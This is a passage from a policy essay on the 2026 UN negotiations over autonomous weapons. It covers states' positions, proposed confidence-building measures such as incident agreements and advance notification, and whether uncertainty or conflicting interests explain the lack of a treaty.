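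The first three would matter greatly to a rival. If B updates its drones, A wants to know whether B tested them again and whether the new version can widen its own search area in flight. The experts agreed that states should be able to understand a weapon's likely effects, and that control and human judgment are needed to comply with the law. But they agreed more fully on what to call the weapon than on how to establish what it does.

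In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch said the report did not reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, had counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate from the group's draft, including 66 parties to the convention. Those 66 are just over half of the parties, which is far short of consensus.

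### Two more years

The parties met again in November 2026 for a review conference, held every five years. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and later refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The conference instead told the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. The parties will decide afterwards whether to make the instrument a binding protocol.

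Jurist reports that campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The News International, also lists Israel among the opponents.

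The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the result a significant step forward, while Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called it an empty agreement. The new mandate goes further than the previous one, which covered only "elements" of an instrument. But any party can still block the text in 2028, so the new wording has not made a treaty much more likely.

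States that want a treaty could avoid the veto. At the September meeting, Panama suggested looking at Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of parties convene a conference to consider a new protocol. States could also negotiate outside the convention, as those that banned anti-personnel landmines did in 1997. Either route might produce stricter rules sooner, but the states whose militaries have invested most in autonomy would probably not take part. South Africa and South Korea both warned against splitting the discussion between forums.

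### Uncertainty as a bargaining tool

Nobody in Geneva had good public data on how autonomous weapons perform. Swissinfo reported before the review conference that the UN and the ICRC could not confirm that anyone had ever used one. Geo News wrote that countries were already using weapons capable of choosing and attacking targets without human intervention. Both reports could be right because, as in Libya, outsiders may not know whether a weapon was operating autonomously.

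At the September meeting, India and Austria both pointed to rapid changes in the technology but drew opposite conclusions. India asked for a mandate that would allow enough time for deliberation, while Austria said there was no more time to dwell on the matter. Russia said it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions, a position that leaves the burden of proof with the states that want a limit.

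Asking for more evidence is a good bargaining position for a state that is content with no limit. The request sounds cooperative, other states can't easily show that it is insincere, and armies can keep fielding weapons in the meantime. By the time the evidence arrives, people may regard having little human control as normal because it has become common practice.

The request can also be sincere. The United States told the same meeting that the group needed more time to work out when states should review a modified weapon, and suggested subgroups on legal and technical questions. The problem is difficult because engineers can reasonably disagree about whether a drone that has passed 299 trials needs a few more after an update or all 299 again.

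One way to distinguish the two is to ask a state what evidence would satisfy it and whether it would help produce that evidence. Suppose A says it can't accept a limit until it knows how often autonomous drones hit the wrong target. B could propose a joint trial. If A refused, the error rate was probably not its real objection. By this standard, the United States deserves some credit for proposing that states voluntarily exchange information on how they apply the law to these weapons, which it described as a confidence-building measure. But each state would choose what to disclose, so the exchange might not cover the disputed facts.

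Some governments have asked for an agreed definition before anything else. A participant in UNIDIR's 2024 workshop answered that states had agreed on confidence-building measures for outer space without defining a space weapon. The argument for waiting has also weakened since September 2026, although the report leaves room for states to revise its description.

Campaigners have responded by relying less on claims about performance. In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic argued mainly that robots could not follow the laws of war because, for example, they could not tell a soldier from a frightened civilian. That is partly a prediction about technology, so opponents could reply that machines would improve. Farge reports in *U.N. talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021) that the United States had already cited precision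 as a possible benefit.

Over time, campaigners gave more weight to the objection that a machine should not decide to kill a person, however accurate it is. This argument doesn't depend on data, so field trials can't refute it, but their results give a government that doesn't share the moral view no reason to change its mind. The argument also leaves open whether two seconds of human attention is enough for a person to count as having made the decision.

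### Washington and Beijing

Agreement between China and the United States would matter most. The closest they have come to a limit on military AI was in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The statement required little shared knowledge, since each side probably wanted this limit whatever the other did. It doesn't mention early warning or advice, so a president who gives the order after an AI program has misread the warning data and recommended a strike would still count as a human in control. Neither side offered a way to check compliance.

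Official talks specifically about AI have been less productive. American and Chinese delegations discussed the technology's risks in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The Chinese side complained about American restrictions on its access to AI technology. Pete Hegseth met China's defence minister, Dong Jun, and said in November 2025 that they had agreed to set up military channels to defuse problems. The two sides could use such channels to exchange messages about a stray drone, but the channels would not reveal what the drone was programmed to do.

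Unofficial talks have gone into more detail. Experts convened by the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have met since 2019 and have worked on, among other things, a shared glossary of AI terms. Such terms matter in a crisis, when one side could misread the other's message. Suppose state A tells state B that its drones are "operating autonomously" near the border. A means that the drones are steering themselves, but B understands that they are choosing whom to attack. A glossary could prevent that mistake if the officers on duty had read it, but it would not help if A had used the ambiguous word on purpose.

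### Rules for encounters and advance warning

Several proposals are meant to reduce the risk of accidents without limiting the weapons. The 2021 CNAS report suggested an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. The 1972 agreement set rules for warships that met at sea, such as keeping clear of each other and not simulating attacks, and the two navies met every year to discuss what had gone wrong.

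An AI version might require an uncrewed boat to stay 500 metres from any crewed ship and turn away if the ship signals. Other ships could see whether the boat complied, but each navy would first have to test whether its own boats could follow the rule in heavy seas or under jamming. The annual meetings may be the most useful part. If B's boats came too close four times in one year, and B said each time that a sensor had failed, A could ask at the next meeting whether B had fixed the fault.

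Regular talks about escalation seem to be one of the more promising ideas, because both sides lose from an accidental collision. In UNIDIR's survey, such talks scored 3.4 for acceptability, compared with 3.0 for a code of conduct for autonomous weapons, so they might be easier to agree on.

Another model is the Vienna Document, a set of confidence-building measures that European countries, the United States and Canada adopted in 1990 and later revised. Participating states exchange military data every year and accept some inspections. They give 42 days' notice of exercises involving at least 9,000 troops, and they invite one another to see new types of major weapons.

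States could similarly announce exercises involving more than, say, 100 uncrewed vehicles, and other states could partly check this by satellite. Announcing software updates would be riskier. If B told A that its drones would get a new recognition program on 1 March, A would know when to start testing new decoys. B could instead announce changes in behaviour, such as "from 1 March, our patrol boats will return to port when they lose contact". A could compare the announcement with what the boats did, and would be less likely to mistake a boat returning to port for an attacking one.

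In February 2022, Ukraine used a Vienna Document procedure to ask Russia to explain the troops massing near the border. Russia did not answer, and invaded less than two weeks later. The procedure could not restrain a government that had decided on war. A notification can still reassure a rival when a state does not intend to attack, and a refusal to explain is a warning.

### Ignorance or conflicting interests

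Conflicting interests explain the deadlock over a treaty better than ignorance does. If ignorance were the main obstacle, positions should have moved as information arrived. According to Farge, Russia, India and the United States were among the countries that doubted the need for a treaty in December 2021, when the previous review conference ended in deadlock. Since then, armies have used far more AI in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. Yet in September 2026, a Geneva philanthropic group quoted by Geo News still named Russia, India and the United States among the main opponents of negotiations. Russia told the preparatory meeting that its position was unchanged. It also said that it saw big advantages in the weapons, so it had little reason to want a ban, whatever the other delegations knew.

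The long argument over a definition had more to do with uncertainty. The American delegate said agreement had been hard to reach partly because the technology was changing so fast. Three years of detailed discussion did bring the sides closer, but the working description they agreed on is not binding. If the experts attach a prohibition to it, the states that lose most will have a reason to reopen the definition.

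Ignorance probably matters most for rules on testing and modified weapons, because even a government that wanted such a rule would struggle to say how much retesting is enough. Interests matter too, since a strict rule would slow an army that updates its drones every month.

Politics and the choice of forum explain the result at A Coruña better than ignorance does. All 85 governments had the same text, and those that signed did not consistently know more or less about battlefield AI than those that didn't. Ukraine, which has more experience with battlefield AI than almost any other country, signed. The United States declined, although it had endorsed the Seoul document in September 2024, before its change of government.

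In *House of Cards* (1992), the strategist Colin Gray argued that arms control fails when states most need it, because the hostility that makes them want limits also prevents them from agreeing on any that matter. On this view, better information about military AI would change little. States would give up what they didn't want anyway, and any other limits would restrain only the states honest enough to keep them. The American and Chinese statement on nuclear weapons fits this description well.

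During the Cold War, the superpowers were hostile and valued their missiles highly, yet they limited them once satellites and carefully designed inspections let each side check the other. Hostility alone does not prevent a deal in Coe and Vaynman's model either. But verification can lead to a deal only if both sides would gain from mutual restraint. In Geneva, Russia and the United States have not said that they would accept a binding limit if someone could verify it. Until a government says so, it is unclear whether better verification would remove the obstacle that is stopping it from accepting one.

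Interests also depend partly on beliefs. A defence ministry that thinks AI guidance makes its drones twelve times as deadly will resist a limit harder than one that thinks it makes them twice as deadly. If trials showed that autonomous drones often attack their own side's troops, some opponents of a treaty might reconsider. Successful trials could just as easily turn supporters against it.
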